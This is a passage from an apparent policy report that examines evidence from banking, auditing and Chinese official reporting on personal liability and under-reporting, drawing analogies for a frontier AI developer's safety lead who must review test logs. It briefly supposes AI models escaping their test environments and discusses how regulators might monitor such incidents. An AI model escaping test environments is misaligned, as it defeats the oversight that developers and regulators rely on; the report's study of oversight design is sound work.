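In the model, deterrence depends on how much breaking the law raises a customer's chance of being reported. A customer who is likely to be reported even if he obeys the law has less to lose by breaking it. Over-reporting can therefore encourage laundering, as well as taking up investigators' time. In this example the middle threshold deters best, but the high one produces fewer errors because most customers are innocent and false alarms outnumber misses. If laundering were much more common, misses would make up more of the errors, and the threshold with the fewest errors would be lower. A bank that tries to minimize errors will usually not choose the threshold that deters best.

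Nobody can directly observe a bank's reporting threshold, so Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues inferred it for each Italian province from the number of bank reports relative to crimes that produce money to launder, such as drug trafficking and fraud. By this measure, the threshold fell every year from 2009 to 2012. Reports rose relative to the volume of banking, while the rate of laundering cases recorded by the police stayed roughly level. The researchers took this as evidence that banks were close to the threshold that deters best, but were raising more false alarms than necessary.

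Their evidence on false alarms comes from the intelligence unit's records. The table shows the share of examined reports that the unit dismissed and an estimate of the share of incoming reports it had not examined.

| Year | Dismissed, as a share of reports examined | Not examined, as a share of reports received |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 2009 | 20.7% | 12.4% |
| 2010 | 13.1% | 27.9% |
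| 2011 | 4.0% | 37.4% |
| 2012 | 5.4% | 7.5% |

The rate of dismissals nearly tripled in the year of the reform, which supports the claim of over-reporting. But by 2011 it had fallen below its old level, although banks were still filing more reports each year. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attributed the improvement to a new computer system at the intelligence unit. The unit also increased its staff from 97 to 121 between 2009 and 2012. If they are right, the rate of dismissals partly measures how well the unit was working, so it is a poor guide to what the banks were sending. Alternatively, banks may have needed two years to learn the new rules and then raised fewer false alarms.

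They had no data on misses. They concluded that misses had declined because, in their model, misses fall when banks lower the threshold. Their estimate of where Italian banks stood is also uncertain. The text relies on a negative correlation between the threshold and laundering, but the coefficient in the results table is positive. The correlation between the threshold and the number of reports is partly built in, because they used the number of reports to calculate the threshold.

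The two Italian studies are compatible, since they cover different periods and different changes. The reform that dalla Pellegrina and colleagues studied applied to every bank at once, so they had no unaffected banks for comparison. Gara and colleagues had such banks, which makes their study the better guide to how a bank responds to pressure from the authorities. Neither study measured how many launderers the banks missed. A regulator of frontier developers would have the same difficulty. It could rate the incident reports it received, but it would need another source, such as planted violations, to estimate what went unreported.

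### Why reports fell in the Netherlands

The clearest evidence that heavy penalties lead to over-reporting comes from *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009), which compared the United States, where fines for missed reports were high, with the Netherlands, where they were low.

Both countries had begun with fixed rules. American banks had to report every cash transaction above $10,000, so launderers split large deposits into smaller ones. In 1996, the United States added the suspicious activity report and deliberately left the definition of "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not easily evade it. The Netherlands made a similar change in 2005. It raised the reporting threshold for certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000 and told banks to report any others that they had reason to connect with laundering.

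American banks and similar institutions filed 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. In the Netherlands, reports, excluding those from money transfer companies, halved from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Dutch banks filed only 5,900 of these, nearly all on their own judgement rather than because a fixed rule required it. The Dutch intelligence unit considered 48% of the banks' reports suspicious enough to pass on.

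Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. Unger and van Waarden put the Dutch rate for 2002 to 2007 at 15 convictions a year per million inhabitants, compared with about 3 in American federal courts. (Their total of 1,200 convictions gives a rate closer to 12 if one divides it by six years, which is still about four times the American figure.)

They thought the size of the penalties explained much of the difference. American authorities had fined Riggs Bank $25 million, AmSouth Bank $50 million and ABN-AMRO $80 million for failing to file reports. The maximum fine in the Netherlands was €150,000, and prosecutors settled three quarters of the cases they received for €175 to €11,250. American law shielded banks from lawsuits by customers they reported, so a needless report carried little legal risk. Dutch officials had also written the new reporting criteria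 with the trade associations of banks and other industries.

These differences make it hard to isolate the effect of the fines. Raising the mandatory threshold would have reduced the number of Dutch reports even if banks had felt no safer. The Dutch intelligence unit could check each report against police, tax and social security records, which may be why it found more launderers. Convictions also depend on how many cases prosecutors bring. Unger and van Waarden emphasised legal culture as a whole, and doubted that the United States could simply adopt the lower fines Takáts had recommended.

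The Dutch pattern may not have lasted. DNB, the Dutch central bank, has since described a sharp rise in banks' reports of unusual transactions and an expansion of its powers to enforce the law. The rise is consistent with low penalties having held reporting down, although banks may also have found more to report.

The number of suspicious transaction reports in the United States has continued to grow. The authorities received over 4.1 million in 2025, including reports from businesses other than banks, and in October of that year they issued guidance meant to reduce needless filings. Such guidance can help by removing the penalty for not reporting cases that it clearly exempts, but it helps compliance officers less with ambiguous cases. An AI regulator could publish similar examples of harmless log entries, but it would have to revise them as models escaped their test environments in new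 ways.

### Penalties on banks and penalties on people

Both the Italian inspections and the large American fines mainly concern the liability of banks. In Italy, the bank, its managers or its employees can be fined for a missed report, and the person responsible may also face criminal charges. Gara and colleagues counted all formal actions the same way because they had too few cases of each type to compare reprimands with fines, let alone fines on banks with fines on managers.

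A penalty on the bank can affect a compliance officer indirectly, if her employer dismisses her or cuts her bonus. The increase in Italian reports may therefore have come from individuals who feared for their jobs rather than fearing personal fines. Boards may also have given their compliance departments more staff. Personal liability would add to the pressure on individuals but would not directly fund more staff to review transactions.

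The Haider case shows that an American compliance officer can be personally penalized for his company's failure to report, but not that this risk changed how others behaved. A researcher could test for such an effect by finding a country that introduced fines for compliance officers without changing those for banks, and comparing the intelligence unit's ratings of reports before and after. Ideally, officers at some banks would be exempt from the new fines, so that those banks could serve as a comparison.

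The same design would be difficult to use for frontier developers. The Italian study could compare against more than 400 uninspected banks, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a change in one company's reports could reflect a new model or a new head of safety. A regulator could still rate the severity of every incident independently of the company that reported it. If a developer began to describe its incidents as more serious after the law made its safety lead liable, while the regulator's ratings stayed the same, the regulator would have reason to suspect that the developer had changed its reporting more than its monitoring.

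## Certified accounts and official accident figures

The researchers who studied Italian banks could not count the launderers that the banks missed. Some hidden problems in company accounts eventually become public, because a company that discovers a serious error must publish corrected figures. Researchers can then check whether its executives had warned of the problem when they signed the original accounts. A similar check is possible for Chinese officials, whose careers depended on the accidental deaths and air pollution they reported.

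### What American executives certify

The U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for the company's *internal controls*, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that whoever approves an invoice cannot also pay it. They must state that they have evaluated these controls and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious deficiency.

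Section 906 requires a shorter certificate backed by criminal penalties. An executive who signs it knowing that the report breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years if the executive does so wilfully.

Executives who make an honest mistake in the accounts are not guilty of false certification. But an executive who certifies that he has evaluated the controls when he has not can hardly claim that he did not know the statement was false. The safety lead at a frontier AI developer might similarly certify that she had checked how her team reviews its logs and had disclosed every serious gap. If she signed without checking, she would be lying about her own work, which is easier to prove than that she knew about a particular intrusion.

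Section 404 also requires management to report publicly each year on whether the company's internal controls work. Management must disclose any *material weakness*, a flaw serious enough that a significant error could well go undetected in the accounts. At larger companies, the auditor must also give its own opinion on the controls.

Nearly every listed company had to start certifying its accounts at about the same time, so researchers have no good comparison group for studying the certificates. They can test the reports on internal controls more directly.

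### Weaknesses that companies did not disclose

In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied companies that had restated their accounts (published corrected versions) because of errors linked to weak controls. All of them should have disclosed a weakness, but only 32.4% did so while their accounts were wrong. The others, and their auditors, reported that the controls were effective.

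A company that said nothing may have concealed its weakness or never noticed it, and the pattern of disclosures suggests that both happened. Companies disclosed more often when their auditors put in more effort, which probably helped to find weaknesses. They disclosed less often when they needed to raise money from outside investors and when they paid the auditor more for non-audit services. Companies that had recently changed managers or auditors disclosed more often, perhaps because newcomers can report a weakness without exposing their own mistakes.

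Some executives may have honestly believed that their controls worked, so the record may look worse in hindsight than it was. Rice and Weber also cautioned that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement.

The share of these companies that disclosed their weakness declined over the years. American companies as a whole were also reporting fewer weaknesses, and Rice and Weber's result suggests that some of that decline came from companies disclosing fewer of their problems rather than from better controls. If a regulator received fewer incident reports from frontier developers each year, it similarly could not tell from the number of reports alone whether there were fewer incidents or developers were reporting fewer of them.

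### Penalties for companies that had given a warning

*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examined what happened to companies after they restated their accounts. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, the sample consisted of 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand, 314 acknowledged weak controls only when they restated, and 211 did neither.

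The researchers found that companies that had given a warning generally fared worse than those that had kept quiet, after allowing for the size and length of the misstatement and for investors' reaction to the correction. If the law worked as intended, the companies that had kept quiet should have fared worse.

| Consequence of the restatement | How much more likely for companies that had disclosed a weakness |
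|---|---|
| Action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | about 6% |
| Class action by investors | 5% to 10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15% to 26% |
| New auditor | 6% to 9% |

Rice and colleagues described the evidence on sanctions by the SEC, which regulates listed companies in the United States, as weaker than the rest. But companies that had given a warning also fared worse when there was evidence that the misstatement was deliberate.

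According to the researchers, this is because managers who have disclosed a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. The disclosure also helps the SEC pick cases it is likely to win. Haider's spreadsheets at MoneyGram were likewise both a warning and evidence of what he knew.

An example with invented figures shows how this rewards silence. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of having to restate its accounts. If it does, its executives lose 100 if they had stayed silent about a weakness and 115 if they had disclosed it. Their average loss is then 20 with silence and 23 with disclosure. Disclosure leaves them better off only if it leads the company to repair the weakness and so reduces the chance of a restatement to about 17% or less. In the reporting model, *K*, the penalty for what a report reveals, discouraged disclosure even when it was smaller than the penalty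 for being caught after silence, and here it is larger.

The comparison leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness, repaired it and never had to restate, and companies that stayed silent and whose errors nobody ever found. The figures may therefore understate how well executives fared after either choice. The companies that disclosed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. Rice and Weber had found that companies in poor financial health and those with earlier accounting problems were more likely to disclose, and such companies might have lost their executives and attracted lawsuits anyway. A strict board might both insist on disclosure and dismiss a finance chief who got the accounts wrong.

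Executives may also keep quiet about a control weakness if it points to something worse, such as fraud. Ege, who studied the link between control weaknesses and fraud, said in a press release from the American Accounting Association (2017) that his results might explain why some companies are reluctant to report weaknesses. He thought the results gave regulators another reason to penalise omissions. Rice and colleagues also wanted stricter enforcement, but conceded that it would be difficult because evaluating controls involves so much judgement.

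### Auditors who sign their own names

A lead partner is responsible for each audit, but for a long time many countries published only the name of the audit firm. Naming the partner puts their reputation at stake, and perhaps exposes them to more lawsuits, without changing the penalties for a bad audit.

The United Kingdom began to require partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that audit quality improved in the first year. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which express reservations about the accounts. Fewer companies met an earnings threshold, and meeting one often indicates manipulated profits. Abnormal accruals also declined. Accruals are the parts of profit that do not correspond to cash received or paid, such as estimated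 losses from customers who will never pay their bills. They are abnormal if a statistical model cannot explain them, and researchers treat large abnormal accruals as a sign that managers have manipulated the figures.

American audit firms opposed a similar rule, arguing that partners already felt accountable and that fear of personal liability would lead them to carry out unnecessary procedures. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies, compromised. From 31 January 2017, the firm had to name the partner in a separate form on the PCAOB's website within 35 days after the company filed the audit report. The report still carried only the firm's signature.

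Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found higher audit quality, higher fees and faster audits in the first year of the American rule. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion in *What's in a Name?*. Comparing the same companies before and after the rule, they too found smaller abnormal accruals, a lower predicted risk of misstatement and higher fees, although auditors seemed to give more incorrect opinions on internal controls. They then checked whether unaffected companies had changed in the same way.

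One comparison group consisted of large companies that had already identified their audit partner in recordings or transcripts of shareholder meetings on their websites. The other consisted of companies whose auditors had signed their reports in the seven months before the rule took effect. Against these groups, the apparent improvement disappeared for eight of the nine quality measures. The exception was that companies subject to the rule recorded bad news in their profits relatively sooner than good news. Their audit fees rose about 4% more than those of the companies that had already named their partners, but not significantly more than those of the companies with earlier reports. If the 4% difference is real, partners may have done the extra work the firms predicted, with little visible benefit.

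Cunningham and colleagues found no statistically significant effect in the United States, but their estimates were precise enough to rule out one as large as the British effect. Carcello and Li had estimated that signatures in Britain reduced abnormal accruals by 4.1% of a company's total assets. In the American comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the plausible range ran from a reduction of 1.9% to an increase of 1.4%.

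The different rules may explain part of this gap. A British partner signs the document that investors read, while an American partner's name appears in a form that few investors may look up. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) noted that early research had found no significant market reaction when these forms appeared. American partners could also already face personal penalties from the PCAOB and lawsuits from investors, so publishing their names may have added little pressure. British law did not allow class actions, so a signature could add more pressure on British partners.

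The British improvement is disputed. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compares British companies with those in four European markets where partners already had to sign, and reports that profit manipulation increased after the British rule. According to its abstract, signatures were mostly ceremonial, especially in sectors with little risk of lawsuits. Carcello and Li had used American and other European companies for comparison. The choice of comparison companies matters a great deal because the rule took effect during a financial crisis, which affected profits differently from country to country.

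Other evidence is mixed. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (S. Liu, 2017) found that Britain's signature requirement gave financial analysts better information, partly because audits improved. But *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay and colleagues, 2014) found no substantial change in audit quality after partners in the Netherlands had to sign. Naming partners might even lower audit quality. In Deng, Kim and Ye's model, from *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, names help other employers judge an auditor's talent, so audit firms may assign partners to less suitable clients to hold back their careers.

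None of these researchers could observe audit quality directly. Cunningham and colleagues would have preferred to count restatements, but in their data a restatement came on average 786 days after the start of the period it corrected. They had to rely instead on signs such as abnormal accruals, which depend on a statistical model of what is normal. This helps explain why competent researchers studying the same British rule can disagree even about the direction of its effect.

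### Ceilings on accidental deaths

In 2004, China's central government set ceilings on accidental deaths for each province. Exceeding them would harm the promotion prospects of the province's officials. The rule resembled strict liability, but the death count came from reports that the officials could influence.

*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. Provinces often reported a figure just below the ceiling and rarely one just above it. Fisman and Wang found this sharp drop in every category of accidental death and interpreted it as a sign of manipulation.

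Real improvements in safety would be unlikely to produce such a pattern, because accidents depend partly on luck. Suppose, with invented figures, that a province has a ceiling of 400 deaths and an expected total of 400. It would have about a 19% probability of ending the year with 391 to 400 deaths, and almost the same probability of ending with 401 to 410. If officials made the province safer, so that the expected total fell to 380, these probabilities would be about 15% and 9%. Safer provinces would exceed the ceiling less often, but higher totals would become gradually rarer, with no abrupt stop at 400.

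Officials whose provinces were near the limit in December could also shut mines or roads for the rest of the year, which would save lives and keep some figures below the limit. Even so, a few late accidents should have pushed several provinces just above it.

Fisman and Wang also found that reported deaths fell further in provinces that extended the incentives to city officials. City officials can do more than a provincial governor to make a particular mine or road safer, but they can also more easily hide an accident there. A larger fall in reported deaths therefore does not by itself mean that fewer people died. The jump at the ceiling shows that officials altered some figures, but it does not establish how many of the missing deaths they prevented and how many they concealed.

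In *Where Are the Missing Dead?* (2023), the political scientist Guoer Liu tried to separate real safety improvements from underreporting. She compared provinces where the death cap changed officials' incentives with other provinces, before and after 2004. She estimated that the cap reduced reported deaths by 33.8% and reported accidents by 29.4%. The decline came entirely from sectors in which officials at the same level could not monitor one another. In her analysis by province and year, reported deaths outside road traffic fell by about 42%, while reported road deaths did not fall. If the cap had simply made officials more careful, one might expect road deaths to have fallen too. Liu concluded that officials report more truthfully when their peers can check them.

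However, mines and factories may be easier for an official to make safer than roads. The provincial estimate for road deaths is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than 40%. The contrast was clearer when Liu repeated the analysis for prefectures, the level of government below provinces. Deaths outside road traffic fell by about 32%, while road deaths probably did not fall by much more than 10%. When she used monthly figures for provinces, the overall decline almost disappeared, and she suspected that missing data were the reason.

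Her data came from a website that listed 13,350 fatal accidents between 2000 and 2005 and matched the records of the national work safety authority. In 2005, the only year she could compare, these records showed fewer deaths per province than the figures Fisman and Wang had obtained from a newspaper and the same authority. Neither data set includes an independent count of the dead. Hospital or burial records might provide one if the officials who report accidents do not control them.

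### Pollution monitors that report directly

Chinese air pollution figures had a similar weakness while they passed through local officials, whom the central government judged partly on air quality. The government then installed automatic monitors that sent readings directly to Beijing. Cities switched on different days, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used this to compare reported concentrations of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after the change.

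When cities started using automatic monitors, reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The air is unlikely to have become a third dirtier just as each city's monitor started, and satellite measurements of haze showed no comparable jump. If the automatic readings were correct, the earlier figures had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Some of the difference could come from better instruments rather than dishonesty. Either way, residents had relied on figures that were too low, since they searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the change.

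The automatic monitors corrected the reports without any new penalty for lying, much as outside checks had in the Gujarat experiment. They did not make anyone diligent, and officials who wanted good figures could still tamper with a sensor or clean only the air around it. But a regulator with reliable readings can punish officials for pollution with less risk that they will just hide it. The death ceilings penalized officials personally without a similarly reliable measure.

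Independent checks are less conclusive when the checker must rely on someone else's records. PCAOB inspectors review how auditors assessed a company's internal controls, and *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* describes a dispute over their findings. When inspectors report that an auditor lacked sufficient evidence for an opinion, auditors reply that they may have done the work but failed to document it. The PCAOB says it considers such explanations before publishing a deficiency, but its inspectors arrive after the audit and cannot observe the work.

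A frontier developer could send a copy of its test logs to an outside body as the model runs, so that the safety lead could neither delete them nor choose which to pass on. The safety lead would then have much less discretion over reporting than Chinese officials had under the death ceilings, although someone would still have to recognise an intrusion in the logs.

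## Reviews and surveys of liability in finance

The United Kingdom's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is the largest working example of a diligence standard. It has applied to banks since March 2016, to insurers since December 2018 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. In the United States, compliance officers in finance face a vaguer standard, which their professional bodies want to narrow. Most of the evidence on both systems comes from what the people affected told regulators, lawyers and trade associations.

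### How the British regime works

A parliamentary commission recommended the regime in 2013. It was concerned that senior bankers had escaped responsibility for failures around the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Two regulators run the regime jointly: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave.

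The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains that every senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities* listing what she answers for. A chief of operations, for example, answers for the firm's internal operations and technology. A senior manager must also answer for the firm's whistleblowing procedures. These statements largely settle in advance who stands in a "responsible relation" to a problem, a question the U.S. Supreme Court left to prosecutors, judges and juries in *Dotterweich*.

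Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and make sure it follows the rules. They may delegate, but the PRA can ask whether they arranged, managed and monitored the delegation properly. They must also disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about. A senior manager therefore has to both find and report violations, even when a report would reveal her own lack of care.

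Parliament originally chose a harsher rule in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, which would have required a senior manager to prove that she had taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. Parliament replaced this reversed burden of proof before it took effect, through the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016, so the regulators now have to prove that she did not take such steps. The change matters most for technical violations. If nobody can establish whether a competent team would have noticed an intrusion, the manager now wins, whereas she would have lost under the 2013 rule. The 2013 rule would also have given her a stronger reason to document everything she did.

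The regulators can fine a senior manager any amount, censure her publicly, suspend her or ban her from the industry. The 2013 Act also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to cause a bank to fail through grossly deficient conduct if she knew of that risk.

Some staff below the senior managers could still do significant harm. Their employers must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs, which is the "certification" in the regime's name.

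### What firms told their regulator

In early 2020, the PRA sent a survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. The survey had two parts, one for the senior manager who oversaw the regime at the firm and one for the department that put it into practice.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Better behaviour in the industry, according to senior managers | 94% |
| Better behaviour in the industry, according to departments | 96% |
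| Better working practices among senior managers and their close colleagues | 83% |
| Better handovers between managers at their firm | 94% |
| Better reporting of misconduct at their firm | 61% |
| Better whistleblowing procedures at their firm | 47% |
| More risk aversion in the industry | about 50% |

The PRA advised caution because it was questioning firms that it regulates. A firm has little to gain from telling its supervisor that the supervisor's main reform has failed. The respondents also ran the regime at their firms, so they were partly rating their own work. They were more positive about the industry as a whole than about their own practices, which they knew much better.

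In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid objected that the sample covered less than a tenth of about 1,500 firms. The sample's size is a smaller problem than the candor of the answers, since 120 well-chosen firms can represent the rest, and surveying all 1,500 would not have made them more candid.

The increase in risk aversion could mean that managers stopped taking reckless risks or that they became too timid. Some firms blamed the increase partly on uncertainty about what they had to document. UK Finance's *SMCR* describes an earlier survey by a trade association and the law firm Ashurst, in which some respondents complained that the regime had led firms to concentrate on recording decisions and actions instead of looking at their culture more broadly.

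The PRA also cited a survey of bank employees by an independent body, the Banking Standards Board. The share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees had less reason than their firms to please the PRA, but the range of employees surveyed had widened over the years, and opinions might have improved even without the regime, as memories of the financial crisis faded.

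A comparison group would help answer that objection. Banks joined the regime more than three years before asset managers, so a researcher could compare how customer complaints or late discoveries of misconduct changed at each between 2016 and 2019. Insurers would be a poorer comparison because a similar regime already covered their senior managers before 2018. Banks also faced other new rules after the crisis, so even comparing them with asset managers would not isolate the effect of personal liability.

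### Few investigations and few notifications

The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and its evaluation in December 2020, when 16 of the investigations were still open. The cases it had completed by then mostly concerned breaches of older standards. It has since fined the chief information officer of the bank TSB for failing to take reasonable steps.

The PRA uses the regime mainly in its everyday supervision. After meeting a firm, PRA supervisors increasingly ask which senior manager is responsible for dealing with a particular risk. In an internal survey in 2019, about 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Any improvement may therefore come as much from clearer responsibilities as from fear of punishment. If so, a law that required AI developers to name the person responsible for reviewing test logs might bring some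 of the same benefit without threatening that person with a fine.

Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers and 104 about certified staff. There are around 7,850 senior management posts, so the rate for senior managers was about one notification a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA called the total modest but found it hard to estimate an appropriate number.

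Pay records offer a rough check on whether firms report breaches of the conduct rules. From 2014 to 2018, firms reported nearly 400 events that led them to reduce the variable pay of somebody responsible. Firms must also submit a notification when they cut someone's pay as discipline for a breach. The periods differ, and a firm can cut a bonus after a bad loss even if nobody broke a rule, but the gap between the number of events and the number of notifications is large enough to suggest that firms may have under-reported breaches. The firms' favourable answers about the regime cannot show whether they did.

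### The reform that began in 2025

The government announced a review of the regime in December 2022. In July 2025, the Treasury and the two regulators published proposals intended to halve the regime's burden on firms. In April 2026, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarised the 58 responses the Treasury had received and set out its decisions.

Most respondents wanted to remove the requirement to certify junior staff from legislation. Firms with many certified employees said the yearly checks required thousands of assessments without clear benefit, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A minority said certification helps staff below the senior managers feel accountable and that standards could slip without it, particularly at smaller firms.

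These responses also reflect the firms' interests. In 2020, firms had a reason to praise the regime to their supervisor, the PRA, and 86% of them told it that certification was mostly or always effective at improving staff behaviour. In 2025, they had a reason to emphasise the burden because the government was offering to cut their costs. Comparing the conduct of certified staff with that of similar employees who didn't need a certificate would give better evidence than either set of responses.

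In April 2026, the regulators made the changes that needed no new law. According to the FCA (2026), they removed overlapping certifications, which should reduce the number of certified roles by about 15%, and raised by 30% many of the size thresholds above which firms must meet stricter requirements. The industry body TheCityUK had complained in October 2025 that the proposals were not ambitious enough to halve the costs.

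The larger changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. On 22 October, the regulators proposed to abolish certification. The FCA estimates that the regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that this cost would fall by about 53%, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Firms would still have to make sure their staff were competent and suitable.

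Firms could also appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for their approval. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) lists the head of internal audit and the chairs of several board committees among these roles. Lawyers told Law360 that this could let in "bad apples". The number of unsuitable candidates the present system keeps out is hard to estimate. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, but firms may have withdrawn some candidates because they expected a refusal.

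Managers, including those appointed by notification, would still have a duty to take reasonable steps. The reform would therefore remove paperwork and screening but not personal liability, and its supporters did not argue that liability had failed. Enforcement could still become harder because firms would update their statements of responsibilities internally without sending each revision to the regulators. The FCA would also raise the threshold for reporting breaches of the conduct rules, according to Lewis Silkin's *SM&CR Overhaul Gathers Pace* (2026), although the PRA already considered the number of reports modest.

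The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. In its *FCA SMCR Review* (2026), Travers Smith expects the final rules to be published in the first half of that year and introduced in the second half, provided the bill has become law.

### What American compliance officers fear

American rules require investment advisers to have procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent violations. The New York City Bar Association's *Report on Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2020) argued that regulators usually judge these procedures after something has gone wrong, when hindsight bias can make a sensible choice look careless. The study in which students judged the Duluth drawbridge case showed how strong that bias can be. The association's compliance committee wrote the report with financial industry trade associations, so it represents the views of people who would benefit from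 less liability.

One of its main examples is Thaddeus North, the chief compliance officer of a brokerage firm. The rules required him to have procedures for reviewing employees' electronic messages. He tried to improve the firm's inadequate procedures, but the new version still contained a blank from a template, "ENTER PERCENTAGE OR OTHER DEFINABLE SAMPLE SIZE". The industry's self-regulatory body suspended him for 30 days and fined him $10,000, and the SEC upheld the sanctions in 2018. The association saw an officer punished despite trying to fix the problem, but anyone who read the document could have spotted the blank without hindsight.

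The case against the chief compliance officer of BlackRock Advisors fits the association's argument better. He had overseen a legal and compliance review that found no conflict of interest in a portfolio manager's stake in a family business. The SEC disagreed and held in 2015 that he had caused the firm's violations. But the association conceded that even his conduct could look egregious in hindsight.

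It also described officers whom the SEC chose not to charge. At Pennant Management, the compliance officer had warned about the risks and repeatedly asked for more resources, but the firm cut $80,000 it had set aside for hiring compliance staff. Another adviser had told its compliance officer to spend only 10% to 20% of his time on compliance.

The association warned that fear of liability could drive good people out of the profession. It cited surveys by the law firm DLA Piper, in which 74% of chief compliance officers were at least somewhat concerned about their personal liability. In the 2016 survey, two thirds said they would think more carefully about future roles because of it. These answers measure worry and intentions, and people who think more carefully about a job may still take it. The association also described the profession as still staffed with highly qualified and motivated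 people.

Similarly, 83% of British firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had not made any senior role difficult to fill. A few had trouble recruiting chief risk officers and chiefs of operations, whose broad duties include technology. Those jobs resemble a safety lead's more than most senior bank posts do, so frontier developers might find recruitment harder than most of the surveyed firms did.

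Regulators replied that they do not target compliance officers. According to the New York City Bar Association, the SEC's head of enforcement said in 2015 that the agency charges them in three situations: when they take part in misconduct, obstruct or mislead the agency, or show a "wholesale failure" to do their job. Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, said that it does not second-guess good-faith judgements. The association accepted that recent cases involving arguably good-faith conduct were relatively rare.

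It replied that nobody knew how serious a lapse had to be to count as a "wholesale failure". In North's case, the SEC used the apparently broader test of whether an officer "fails meaningfully to implement" compliance programmes. Officers can reasonably fear even a rare charge if it would end their careers and they cannot tell which mistakes would lead to it.

### A proposed test for charging them

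A year later, the New York City Bar Association's *Framework for Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2021) proposed factors for the SEC to consider before it charged an officer over her compliance work. They would not bind the agency. Before alleging a wholesale failure, the SEC should conclude that:

- the officer did not make a good-faith effort
- the failure concerned a central part of the compliance programme
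- it lasted a long time, or she had several chances to correct it
- it broke a specific obligation
- the SEC had already issued rules or guidance on the subject
- something made her conduct worse, such as ignoring an earlier warning from the SEC.

Three further factors would count in the officer's favour: a lack of resources or authority, voluntary disclosure and cooperation, and policies she had proposed or introduced in good faith.

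The association argued that charging compliance officers could increase violations, because some would leave for safer jobs and others would become less involved in the business, though regulators want them closely involved. It offered no data on violations. It also argued that charges do little to deter officers who cannot control their colleagues or their own budgets. This second argument is more convincing for an officer like Pennant's than for one who has the staff but does not use them.

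Under a similar framework for AI, the safety lead whose team left its logs unread for more than three weeks would probably not be charged, because it was a single lapse and a regulator might not yet have issued guidance on reading such logs. The association did not think reviewing electronic messages was normally central enough to justify charging an officer like North, and a regulator might view logs the same way. The lead would then have little reason to fear liability for careless monitoring, especially of new technical violations, because guidance on those tends to come late.

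She would, however, have more reason to be candid. Credit for voluntary disclosure is a personal safe harbour that reduces the penalty for what her report reveals about her. Credit for a lack of resources would encourage her to tell her superiors in writing that nobody had time to read the logs. She might write such a memo only to protect herself, but it would make it harder for the people who control the budget to claim they did not know.

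The *Firm and CCO Liability Framework* (2023) from the NSCP, an American association of compliance professionals, supported the City Bar's proposal and what it called the City Bar's recklessness standard. It also recommended that regulators examine a firm's support for its compliance officer during routine inspections as well as enforcement investigations. The NSCP's surveys had found that many firms still treated compliance as a cost and denied it the resources or authority to correct weaknesses. An inspector who asked a frontier developer about its support for its safety lead before any incident would also avoid judging the lead's resources with hindsight.

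## Cases against technology and security managers

Technology and security managers are in a position closer to the safety lead's than compliance officers such as North are, because they are responsible for computer systems whose faults few outsiders can see. Compliance officers are usually responsible for written procedures, which any examiner can read. Carlos Abarca of the British bank TSB relied too heavily on a supplier's assurances. Joe Sullivan of the ride-hailing company Uber concealed a theft of data. Tim Brown of the software company SolarWinds faced a lawsuit that quoted warnings he and his colleagues had written to one another.

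### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

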